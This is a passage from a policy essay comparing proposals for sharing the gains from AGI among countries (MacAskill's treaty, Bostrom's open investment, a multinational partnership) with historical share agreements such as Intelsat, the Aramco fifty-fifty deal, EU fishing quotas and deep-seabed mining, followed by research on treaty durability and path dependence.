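The treaty would also need a default for when members can't reach the two-thirds vote required to decide whether a country is in good standing. MacAskill doesn't specify one. If every country started in good standing and kept it until members voted otherwise, the United States could protect a friend by blocking the vote. If each country first had to win a vote, the United States could block that vote to keep out any country it chose.

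None of these penalties would work against the United States, because enforcement is also a major decision and US votes could block it. MacAskill proposes physical safeguards instead. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the organisation's data centres. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of every model, and nobody could use a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These ideas are in his proposal but not in the treaty text, and he accepts that the United States might refuse the switches. If these safeguards worked, they would do more than a voting rule to stop a country with AGI from taking everything.

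### A new settlement within five years of AGI

The draft treaty is an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide whether AGI had arrived.

Forethought gives a good reason to wait: people will be better able to design lasting institutions once they have thought longer and have AGI to help. Waiting is riskier for the shares because of the commitment problem. The percentages in the treaty might last only until the profits became enormous.

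The draft has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the old shares continued, every country that benefited from them could refuse any change. If they lapsed, the countries with data centres on their soil, above all the United States, would be in the strongest position. A treaty could reduce that risk by keeping the old shares until members agreed on new ones. It could also make the payments to poor countries permanent while leaving control of the organisation open to renegotiation.

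### Buying shares instead of negotiating them

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that countries could buy their shares of AI's gains. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people, companies and governments anywhere can invest in them. The plan could start without a treaty, though countries could add treaties later to protect investors.

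Bostrom points out that the existing system already works roughly like this. It has moved closer to this arrangement since he wrote in mid-2025, when Anthropic was still private. After its listing, anyone with a brokerage account with access to the Nasdaq can buy its shares, though the co-founders could still outvote them on general shareholder matters.

Bostrom would also separate income from control. He sketches three classes of shares, all with the same claim on profit. Each class A share has one vote, each class B share ten and each class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy class A. Classes B and C might be only for citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI development, with class C going to founders and other key parties. If a company issued 900 class A shares, 99 class B and one class C, the class A shareholders would get 90 percent of the profit but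 only 31 percent of the votes, and the single class C share would have 35 percent of the votes.

Even rivals of the host country could invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. China might then have less reason to race, because it would profit if the American company won, though Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own AI programme anyway. Allowing such investment would require a large change in American policy, because the United States reviews foreign investments for security risks and can block them.

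The host country's power to tax puts every foreign investor at a disadvantage. If an American company earned $1 trillion, a foreign government with 10 percent of the shares would get at most $79 billion after US corporate tax. On the same earnings, an owner of 10 percent of MacAskill's organisation would get $100 billion if members exempted the organisation from tax, as they usually do for international organisations. Bostrom notes that other countries might prefer an international organisation for this reason.

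He wants the host government to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it. Bernie Sanders's bill, which would take half of a company's equity, would presumably count as confiscatory. So a strong version of the promise would protect foreign investors by preventing Americans from claiming a larger public share. A weaker version would allow higher ordinary taxes, but then investors couldn't be sure how much of the profit they would keep.

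### Those who can't afford to buy

Many countries could not afford a stake. At Anthropic's listing valuation, even 0.1 percent of the company would cost $1.5 billion, more than a tenth of Malawi's annual GDP. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. If the US government took over AI development, 95.8 percent of the world's population would own none of it.

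He supports this with Gini coefficients, estimating a figure of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States owned the whole project and divided it equally among Americans, the figure would be 0.96. Open investment is slightly more equal by this measure, but it would give nothing directly to people with no savings, and American ownership would give nothing directly to non-Americans. The figure for MacAskill's division would probably be somewhat below 0.9 if every government shared its income equally among its citizens, which is a very generous assumption.

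Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or a fund controlled by the United Nations could buy shares for people who can't. For $15 billion, a little less than Britain spends on foreign aid in a year, such a fund could have bought 1 percent of Anthropic at its listing. If the company earned $1 trillion a year and paid it out, that stake would bring in $7.9 billion a year, or about $11 for each of the world's nearly 700 million poorest people. But the fund could lose most of its money if the company failed. Aid agencies would also have to spend less on vaccines and food today to pay for the stake.

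### Is property safer than a treaty?

Bostrom argues that property law could be more reliable than a new organisation because courts and investors already understand it. American law gives this some support. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue under that rule. A treaty has less protection, since Congress can override it with an ordinary law. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation.

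Foreign property isn't completely safe either. The United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and a future Congress could raise taxes on AI companies far above today's rate. Bostrom also argues that if powerful people in many countries, including the United States, owned shares, they would resist any attempt to seize the company. Those shareholders would also resist sharing the profits with anyone else.

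Forethought's more basic objection is that companies have no rules designed for the power AGI could give their owners. If the first project to build AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage, its owners would in effect run the world. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even if the board kept control, a few large shareholders would have the final say. Forethought also expects the host government to take over any company that came close, probably in a hurry and without involving other countries.

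Bostrom answers that either the company or the government can stop a dangerous project at a regulated company, while only the government can stop a project of its own. He points out that very few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after Roosevelt's death. Both arguments have force, but they concern different dangers. Wide share ownership can spread the income from a successful company, but if the company becomes more powerful than the courts that protect its shareholders, the shares might be worth no more than a promise in a treaty.

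### A partnership without the United States and China

The third plan would leave out the countries most likely to lead. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), an international group that includes several Oxford researchers, propose it in a memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Countries with strong AI research but too little money or computing power to keep up alone would build advanced models together, pooling their computers, researchers and data. The group estimates that the European Union had only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

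The blueprint contains no percentages. The founders would decide whether all members receive licences to use the models or receive rights in proportion to the money, computing power and staff they contribute. Most of the gains would come as cheap and reliable access to AI, and the members' own companies would keep the profits from using it. Existing shareholders in American companies would keep everything they own, but those companies might face a new competitor. Even a model somewhat behind the best could help members if it stopped American companies from charging monopoly prices.

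The cost is the weakest part of the case. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it $20.6 billion. They count more than €20 billion in existing EU commitments, but Anthropic alone has committed at least $231 billion to Google and Amazon over the next decade. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members could spend less by choosing promising new methods, and cite DeepSeek as a company that came close to the frontier cheaply. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of them work in the United States now, so the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

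Seven European countries have started something similar on a much smaller scale. In December 2026 they launched EFAI, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, with publicly funded computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The pledges average €160 million a year, which wouldn't pay for one leading training run. A modest laboratory could still be useful. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that although no middle power can match the United States or China alone, together they can keep some real choice over the technology they use.

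### The three plans side by side

| | MacAskill's draft treaty | Bostrom's open investment | Abecassis and colleagues' partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the gains | Member states, buyers and, through 10% of equity, countries in good standing | Shareholders anywhere, and the host country through tax | Member countries, mainly through access to models |
| Who decides | The United States on most matters, two-thirds of votes on major ones | Shareholders and directors, within the host country's laws | Whoever the founding members choose |
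| Existing shareholders of AI companies | Lose the right to build the most powerful models independently, and can become contractors | Keep their shares and can sell to new investors | Keep their shares and may face competition |
| How the terms change | Two-thirds of votes, then a new settlement after AGI or by 2045 | Share sales, company votes and changes in the host country's law | By agreement among the members |

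Only MacAskill's draft would give poor countries an income without requiring them to buy or contribute anything. He admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that other countries could get most of the benefits by influencing a few important decisions and leaving the rest to the United States. That is a reasonable answer to complaints about control, but it doesn't explain why the poor countries' 10 percent should be so easy to cut, since making those payments harder to change would not reduce US control over AI.

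MacAskill's other hesitations are about giving one organisation a monopoly. The organisation could abuse its power, innovate less than competing companies or make worse decisions because of bureaucracy. It would also face little pressure to lower its prices, and higher prices could cost people more than they received in dividends. A public fund that owned half of every AI company would carry the same risk.

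Canada, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea could also join either plan, as founders of MacAskill's organisation or as partners in a project without the United States. MacAskill lists the threat of such a project among the ways these countries could get the United States to negotiate. Governments that would prefer a treaty with the United States could therefore still have reason to build a serious joint laboratory, provided they decided in advance what they would want in exchange for giving it up.

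## Have agreements that fixed national shares lasted?

A treaty that divided AI's gains would have to last through the years when those gains became large. Governments and companies have previously fixed shares in satellite communications, oil, fish and seabed minerals. Only the fishing shares lasted much more than twenty years, and foreigners still received part of the income from them.

### Intelsat

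In August 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill uses as the model for his draft treaty. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962. Telephone companies and the general public each held half of Comsat's shares, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. The American share of Intelsat's income therefore went to Comsat rather than to the Treasury, which could only tax that income.

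Intelsat's founders set each member's quota from estimates of its telephone traffic. The founding agreement, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave Comsat, the American member, 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. The estimates included domestic calls over very long distances, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. A member's quota determined its votes, its part of the costs and its part of the return on capital. Intelsat expected to spend $200 million at first, so Comsat owed $122 million.

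Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and the original members' quotas would shrink in proportion. At that limit, Comsat's quota would fall from 61 to 50.6 percent, still enough to block any decision. It couldn't win the most important votes alone, because those also needed 12.5 points from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so with their support the United States could then outvote all of Europe on those matters.

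The Europeans accepted this partly because the terms were temporary. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The founders also agreed that the temporary terms would stay in force until permanent ones replaced them. MacAskill's draft leaves open what would happen if the talks dragged on.

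That default favoured the United States, and so did the rule for approving the permanent agreement. According to the UN Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, approval needed two-thirds of the members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, so Comsat could block it with its half of the quotas.

The United States let the permanent agreement through anyway, and it took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. It capped American votes at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, and took the management of the satellites away from Comsat after a transition that ended in 1979. Every country got one vote in a new assembly, but a board whose votes depended on use still ran the organisation from day to day. Kuwait got only part of what it wanted. In a statement included in Intelsat's *Statements of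 Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), it had objected to voting by use because fewer than ten countries would control more than two-thirds of the shares.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the Americans gave way, as they had expected to from the start. Everyone thought the American technological lead would shrink, so the United States traded later influence for control over early decisions, especially the choice of satellite type. It also wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed foreign governments to build or allow ground stations. The cap applied to votes, while investment was still based on use, so Comsat lost more control than income.

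A country that led in AI might expect its lead to grow, and waiting would then strengthen its position. Forethought concedes that the United States might be less willing to make the same trade in that case. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will keep a promise to renegotiate while it still needs its partners, but weak evidence about what it will do once it no longer needs them.

Competition did more than voting rules to end the arrangement. Domestic satellites took some of Intelsat's business in the 1970s, regional ones followed in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took most of its telephone calls in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge rich and poor countries the same prices, so when rivals forced its prices down in rich countries, poor ones benefited too. The rich countries gradually lost interest in supporting this, and the end of the Cold War removed America's main reason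 for doing so. In 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised, and Intelsat privatised in 2001. The members' telecommunications companies became shareholders, and private equity firms bought the business in 2005 for about $3 billion and took on its debts.

### The fifty-fifty oil deal

Aramco was an American-owned company that produced oil in Saudi Arabia under a 1933 concession. It paid the king, Ibn Saud, a royalty on each barrel. In November 1950 he decreed an income tax of 20 percent on company profits. Aramco protested that this broke the 1933 agreement. Time reported soon afterwards that the Saudi finance minister replied that even the United States sometimes raised its taxes, and that one of Aramco's owners had already agreed to an equal split in Venezuela. A second decree, on December 27, set a 50 percent tax for oil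 companies, and three days later Aramco accepted an equal split.

Aramco's owners lost little, because the American treasury paid for most of the change. A royalty is a business expense, so it reduces taxable profit. An income tax paid to a foreign government can count as a credit, which reduces the American tax bill dollar for dollar. Suppose Aramco earned 100 before royalties and taxes, and the American tax rate was 40 percent. If it paid Saudi Arabia a royalty of 20, it would owe 32 in American tax, but if it paid the same 20 as a creditable income tax, it would owe only 20.

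| | Royalty only | Royalty and Saudi income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 20 | 50 |
| US Treasury | 32 | 2 |
| Aramco | 48 | 48 |

In the first column, the company owes the US government 40 percent of the 80 left after the royalty, or 32. In the second, Saudi Arabia adds an income tax of 30, and the company subtracts all of it from the 32.

The real figures were similar. Funkhouser's *Memorandum of Conversation*, written in January 1951, records the 1950 results that an Aramco executive gave the State Department. After expenses and $6 million of American tax, Aramco had $220 million left, and Saudi Arabia would get $110 million of it. The executive said the new Saudi laws had "virtually eliminated" the company's American taxes, though its owners would still pay some tax on their dividends.

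Other American oil companies in the Middle East soon made the same arrangement. By 1953 it was costing the US Treasury about $200 million a year, according to Byroade's *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State*. Treasury officials were auditing Aramco's tax return, but they didn't want sole responsibility for allowing the transfer and planned to consult congressional leaders. Byroade wanted the executive branch to settle the question. He thought that whatever Washington decided, the oil states could get the same result by making the companies incorporate locally.

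The United States, then the leading country, gave a large and lasting share of its companies' profits to foreign governments without a treaty or a vote in Congress on the transfer. The tax credit continued after the fifty-fifty deal ended. In the late 1970s, 85 percent of what Aramco paid Saudi Arabia for oil still counted as income tax, according to Time's *Gushing profits, big tax breaks and divided loyalties*, and President Carter was promising to tighten the rules.

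With a similar credit for taxes on AI, an American company could subtract a French tax from its American tax bill. It would then have little reason to lobby against the French tax, and the dispute would be between the two treasuries. American rules have denied the credit for digital services taxes since 2022, so American companies pay both taxes.

### The obsolescing bargain

The terms in Saudi Arabia began to change within two years. The 1950 deal divided the profits left after American tax. In 1952 a royal decree cancelled the exemption for profits that oil companies had paid out in foreign taxes. The decree survives in the UK Foreign Office file *Relations between the Arabian American Oil Company (ARAMCO) and the Saudi Arabian Government* (1952).

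Much larger changes came twenty years later. The oil states raised their tax rates and the official prices on which they charged tax, and Persian Gulf governments' income rose from 86 cents a barrel in 1970 to $1.24 in 1971, according to the magazine Resources. In late 1972 the companies agreed to sell Saudi Arabia and three other Gulf states a 25 percent stake in their concessions, rising in steps to 51 percent by 1983. The price of the stakes depended on the book value of the equipment, with some allowance for inflation but none for the profits the companies would have made on future oil.

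That timetable became obsolete almost at once, when Arab producers stopped selling oil to Israel's supporters in October 1973 and world prices soared. MEED's *Saudi Aramco* describes the result as a cartel of companies giving way to a cartel of states. The Saudi government owned 60 percent of Aramco in 1974. In 1980 it bought the remaining 40 percent and backdated the purchase to 1976 (Saudi Aramco's *1980s*). It negotiated the purchase of the company, at a price that neither side has published, while several other oil states seized theirs (Arab News' *How Aramco fueled Saudi-US ties*).

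The economist Raymond Vernon had described the general pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. A company has a strong bargaining position before it invests, because it can go elsewhere, but its position weakens afterwards because it can't take the wells with it.

Suppose an oilfield costs 100 to develop and 5 a year to run, and brings in 45 a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company won't invest unless it expects to keep at least 15 a year, so the government can ask for at most 30. Once the wells are built, the company will keep pumping if it gets anything above 5 a year, so the government can ask for almost 40. Both sides know this at the start, but the government has no way to bind its successors.

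A host government needed a way to sell its oil as well as the leverage that sunk investment gave it. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the big oil companies supplied their customers from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait instead. Iranian production stopped, and a CIA-backed coup removed the prime minister in 1953. By 1973 the world had little spare oil, so companies could no longer easily punish a government by replacing its country's oil.

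AI data centres are only partly like oil wells. An American company that built a data centre in the Gulf couldn't move the building or the power lines, but chips account for most of the cost and lose their value within a few years. If the government suddenly raised the company's taxes, it would soon be left with outdated hardware unless the company kept sending new chips. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin, in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987), found little sign of obsolescing bargains in industries where technology kept changing. Countries that host data centres may therefore have to wait longer than Saudi Arabia did for better terms, and could lose bargaining power if the newest models and chips went elsewhere.

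### European fishing quotas

The European Union's fishing shares have lasted much longer. In the late 1970s, as coastal states extended their fishing zones to 200 miles, the EU's predecessor took over managing its members' new waters. Ministers set a total catch for each stock every year. In January 1983 they agreed what percentage of each total every country would get, a system known as relative stability.

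According to *The Common Fisheries Policy* (Sobrino and Sobrido, 2017), officials first based the percentages on each country's average catch between 1973 and 1978. They then added allowances for regions that depended heavily on fishing and for catches that members had lost when countries outside the bloc closed their waters. The European Commission (1980) admitted that the averages produced anomalies, for instance where a fishery had shut completely for conservation. Ministers then bargained over the results.

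A percentage share still applies when the total changes. Spain has 90 percent of the anchovy in the Bay of Biscay and France has 10 percent, so a total of 25,000 tonnes gives Spain 22,500 tonnes and France 2,500. If the stock shrank by half, each country would lose half its tonnage.

Ireland and Britain wanted more protection than that, and got a minimum tonnage for some stocks under an exception called the Hague Preferences. When the total is low, the two countries can ask for a quota halfway between their ordinary percentage and the minimum. If Ireland's percentage gave it 1,000 tonnes and its minimum was 1,600, it would get 1,300, and the other countries fishing that stock would lose 300 tonnes between them. Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany and the Netherlands have opposed the exception for years, but it has survived too.

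A British minister told Parliament in 1990 that the percentages hadn't changed since 1983, apart from minor adjustments (Hansard (1990)). They also survived reforms of the fisheries policy in 1992, 2002 and 2013. A recent study, *Fishing quotas and decision making in the EU*, still treats them as "virtually constant over time".

The shares have lasted largely because they continue by default. Another minister said in 1998 that they would continue after 2003 unless the member governments decided otherwise (Hansard (1998)). Changing them requires a large majority, and every tonne one country gains must come from another. In 2009 the Commission pointed out that the quotas no longer matched what national fleets needed and proposed changing the system, but the governments kept it. Governments can also swap quotas with each other, which makes the old percentages easier to accept.

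Countries that joined later could not reopen the deal. Spain had applied to join in 1977 with a fleet nearly three-quarters the size of the members' combined fleets, and most members wanted the system in place before they negotiated with Spain. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, they had to accept the 1983 percentages. The EU's highest court later confirmed that joining gives a country no right to a review of those percentages. The founders of an AI treaty could protect themselves in the same way, and a large country that joined late might find the original shares almost impossible to change.

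The fixed percentages did not always keep the income in the country. Spanish companies bought British fishing boats, or registered their own boats in Britain, and then fished from the British quota. Parliament tried to stop them with a law in 1988, but the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain could not require the owners to be British. Morin (2000), in *The fisheries resources in the European Union*, notes that a government can demand a "real economic link" between a ship and its flag state, but finds the phrase too vague to have much effect. A BBC investigation found that ships owned by Dutch, Spanish and Icelandic companies held 55 percent of England's quota by value in 2019. Britain still had its full percentage of the fish, but the profits belonged to the boats' owners. The same would happen with AI if foreigners bought the companies that used a country's share of computing power.

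### What Brexit changed

Leaving the EU gave Britain the best chance any member has had to escape the 1983 quota shares. Its fishing industry had argued for decades that the shares were unfair because they were based on past catches rather than on the fish in British waters. The NFFO, the main English fishing federation, called in its *Weekly Brexit Update* for new quotas that matched the fish in those waters.

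Britain got part of the extra fishing quota it wanted in the trade agreement of December 2020. The EU gave up quota equal to a quarter of the value of what EU boats caught in British waters, in steps that ended in 2026. The British government put the gain at about £146 million a year. Ireland estimated that it would lose about 15 percent of the value of its quota, more than any other member. The EU countries largely kept the old percentages for dividing what was left.

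Britain's fishing industry had hoped for much more, but Britain exports most of the fish it catches, largely to the EU, and the two sides had negotiated fishing and trade together. Either side can end the fishing terms at nine months' notice, but the main trade terms would end too. In May 2025 Britain agreed to let EU boats keep fishing in its waters until June 2038. A share of fish worth a few hundred million pounds was safer when it was tied to trade worth hundreds of billions. An AI treaty could also tie its shares to other trade, as long as that trade still mattered to the leading country.

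### The deep seabed

The fourth agreement divided gains that nobody had yet made, so it most resembles the AI proposals. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked governments to treat the ocean floor beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Parts of that floor are covered in potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, and many people expected companies to start mining them soon.

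The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set in advance what companies would pay to mine the deep seabed. A company would pay a new body, the International Seabed Authority, 5 percent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 percent after that, or it could pay a lower charge plus a share of its mining profits, up to 70 percent. It would also have to identify two promising sites and leave one for the Authority or a developing country.

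Suppose a mine produced metals worth $1 billion a year. The first charge would raise $50 million a year initially and $120 million later. If the Authority's 170 present members divided the money equally, each would get about $294,000 a year at first and $706,000 later. But the convention required only "equitable sharing" and left the formula to the Authority.

The United States voted against the convention. Ronald Reagan's government objected to limits on production, to a rule that could force companies to sell their technology, and to the review procedure. Under that procedure, twenty years after mining began, three-quarters of the members could have changed the mining rules for everyone, including countries that had refused to ratify the change. The procedure helped to keep the United States out, although a review clause had earlier helped to persuade the Europeans to join Intelsat.

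The Americans also had an alternative. Congress had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and the United States made agreements with Britain, West Germany, Japan and others to avoid disputes over mining sites. The American law included a tax of 0.75 percent of the metals' value to pay for sharing under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990 without raising anything, because no one was mining.

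By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect a year later. Almost all were developing countries, which had neither the money nor the technology to mine the seabed. In July 1994 they accepted a new agreement that removed most of what the rich countries disliked. It abolished the fixed payment rates, the production limits, the forced sales of technology and the majority review. Future payments would have to be in line with those for similar mines on land. It also guaranteed a council seat to the country with the largest economy in 1994, the United States. Most rich countries then joined, but the US Senate has never voted on the convention, so that seat remains empty.

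The Authority was still negotiating its mining rules in 2025 and had no mining income to share. That April, President Trump told officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law for seabed outside any country's waters. Days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. Another subsidiary, sponsored by the small island state of Nauru, already had exploration rights there from the Authority. Earlier applicants had given up that site for the benefit of developing countries.

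An American permit would let The Metals Company mine without the approval of the International Seabed Authority or any payment to it. The Authority and China objected, and in July 2025 the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, let companies apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time, and The Metals Company filed a new application for a larger area. The company did not yet have a permit to mine.

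Trump's order also asked officials to study whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible. So the United States might still share some of them, but largely on its own terms. Other countries' best response is probably to refuse the metal. Japan, which belongs to the convention, could do this because the company has planned to process its first nodules there.

### Why some shares lasted longer

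The rules for changing a share mattered most where the members still needed each other.

| | Alternatives to the agreement | Who could change the shares | Planned review | How long the first terms lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Weak at first, then rival satellites and cables | Two-thirds of members with two-thirds of quotas | Yes, from 1969 | Just over 8 years |
| Aramco | Good for the company before it invested, and for the Saudis after 1970 | Company and king by contract, the king alone in practice | None | About 20 years, with changes from 1952 |
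| EU fishing | Leaving the EU and risking trade with it | A large majority of governments | Reforms about every ten years, but the old shares continue by default | Since 1983, or 37 years for Britain |
| Deep seabed | National mining laws | Three-quarters of members after the review | 15 years after mining began | 12 years, without ever applying |

EU governments have roughly comparable power and bargain with each other over hundreds of other matters, so a country that abandoned the fishing shares would have lost out in other negotiations. Saudi Arabia had less to fear by 1973, because it could sell its oil without the companies' goodwill. The United States had little to lose by rejecting the seabed terms, since its companies might never have wanted to mine under them.

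Bargaining power changed most in two cases, and in opposite directions. The United States became less dominant in satellites and had agreed beforehand to give up some control. Saudi Arabia became stronger and took more than the contract allowed. Advanced AI could resemble either case. If followers were likely to catch up, the leader would have reason to offer generous permanent terms early. If the leader pulled further ahead, it would be in a position like Saudi Arabia's, with fewer people able to object.

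The length of the review period seems to have mattered less than what happened if members could not agree on new terms. Intelsat's founders and the EU both let the old terms continue in that case. In Europe this protected the original shares for decades because most countries found them acceptable. At Intelsat the United States used the same rule to delay new terms, but only for three years.

These four cases can't show how often such agreements survive. Researchers and campaigners pick famous cases like these because something dramatic happened in them. Even if the four had been drawn at random, they would be too few to estimate the rate well. If one of the four had kept its original shares, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 81 percent.

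### How often countries leave or renegotiate

Larger studies count withdrawals, which are rare. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer reported about 1,550 withdrawals across roughly 5,400 treaties with three or more parties since 1945. Many of those treaties had dozens of members, so only a small fraction of memberships ended this way. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. Countries were more likely to leave when their aims had diverged from those of other members, or when an important member had already left.

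International organisations as a whole are less durable than those figures suggest. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of International Organizations* (2020) that well over a third of those founded since 1815 no longer existed.

None of this research measures whether shares stayed the same. Hardly anyone has left the seabed treaty, so it would count as a success in Helfer's data, even though its members removed the payment rates before it took effect. Britain's departure from the EU counts as a withdrawal, but most of the fishing shares remained in place afterward.

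Governments often plan for renegotiation when they don't know who will gain. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of treaties and found that countries were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when its future benefits were uncertain. An AI treaty would involve more uncertainty than almost any in her sample, so a short first term like Intelsat's would be normal.

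Better figures exist for contracts between governments and companies. For *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), J. Luis Guasch studied more than 1,000 infrastructure contracts in Latin America and the Caribbean. The parties had renegotiated 30 percent of them, after an average of only 2.2 years. For water contracts, the share was 74 percent. Companies started most of these renegotiations, whereas Vernon's argument would suggest that governments did. Many companies had won the contract with a low bid, then asked for better terms when the government could no longer easily replace them. A government that relied on one AI company to run its hospitals and tax offices could be in the same position.

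Agreements on shares can also break down when profits rise, and oil is the best-studied case. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found that between 1960 and 2006 governments were more likely to seize oil companies when prices were high and when political institutions were too weak to restrain them. A fixed share of AI profits would likewise be hardest to defend if the profits turned out much larger than expected. Many later oil contracts automatically raise the government's percentage as prices or profits rise, so that the government has less to gain from breaking the contract. The brackets in the Windfall Clause would also raise the percentage owed as AI profits grow.

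## Do early institutions decide who is rich much later?

An early share of AI's gains could matter long after the agreement that set it ends. A country could spend the money on schools and power plants that keep it ahead, or the people who got rich first could use their wealth to defend the rules that made them rich. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an early choice shapes later outcomes because it becomes hard to reverse. They have mostly looked for it in colonial history, by asking whether places with harsher early institutions are still poorer. *Persistence studies* (Cioni, Federico and Vasta, 2022) counted 75 articles in ten leading economics journals since 2001 that trace present outcomes to historical roots. The most famous report very large effects, many of which are now in serious doubt.

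### How an early lead can last

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The proportion of red balls eventually settles near a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If the first draw is red, the chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises that chance only to 54 percent.

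The urn is an example of increasing returns, because a colour that gets ahead becomes more likely to gain again. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) applied the idea to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all buyers value product A at 10 and product B at 8, and the rest value them the other way round. Each earlier sale of a product adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. Once A has sold 21 more units than B, even people who prefer B will buy A, and B will never sell again. If buyers arrive in random order, one product will get that far ahead after about 440 sales on average. Arthur concluded that the winner isn't necessarily the better technology, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

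The economic historian Paul David had made a similar argument in 1985 about the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought survived because typists had learned it and offices had bought it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that any rival keyboard was better. People can also escape a costly standard if they all switch together. The encyclopedia article *Path dependence* explains that a railway gains from having the same gauge as its neighbours, so no company wants to change alone. But in 1886 railways across the American South moved the rails on about 11,500 miles of track in two days so that their trains could run on northern lines.

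Early choices may be harder to reverse in politics than in markets. The political scientist Paul Pierson pointed out in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that a bad law, unlike a bad product, has no competitors to displace it. Whoever wins power can also use it to rewrite the rules. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed this point in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), which distinguishes legal power, such as votes, from the power that comes from money, organisation and force. When a reform reduces an elite's legal power, the elite has more reason to spend money on lobbying, bribery or violence, and may keep the economic rules it wants. After the American Civil War, southern planters lost their slaves but kept most of their land. Southern states later used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and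 farm labour stayed cheap for decades.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, suggest other reasons institutions can last. Courts and limits on government are expensive to set up, so new rulers who inherit a system for extracting wealth from the population may prefer to keep using it. Each member of a small elite also gains more from such a system. If the rulers take 100 in total, ten rulers would get 10 each, but a thousand would get only 0.1 each. People whose investments depend on the present rules will also want to keep those rules.

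### Settler deaths and property rights

It is hard to show that institutions made countries rich, because rich countries can also afford better courts and more honest governments. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore looked for an instrumental variable, meaning something that affected institutions long ago but has no other influence on income today. They chose the death rate European settlers would have faced in 64 former colonies.

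Europeans settled in large numbers where they could expect to survive, as in New Zealand and Canada, and demanded secure property and limits on government. In places where malaria and yellow fever killed them, such as the Congo, colonial powers built governments mainly to extract wealth. Both kinds of institutions outlasted colonial rule. Acemoglu and colleagues think these diseases are unlikely to explain today's poverty directly, because they did much less harm to local adults, who had some immunity. British troops in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 70 to 170 per 1,000 a year, compared with 11 to 13 for local troops.

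"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" found that death rates among European settlers more than a century earlier explained over a quarter of the variation in how safe property was from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. It estimated that Nigeria's income could eventually rise as much as sevenfold if its institutions became as good as those of Chile, which was over 11 times as rich. An earlier version of the paper attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

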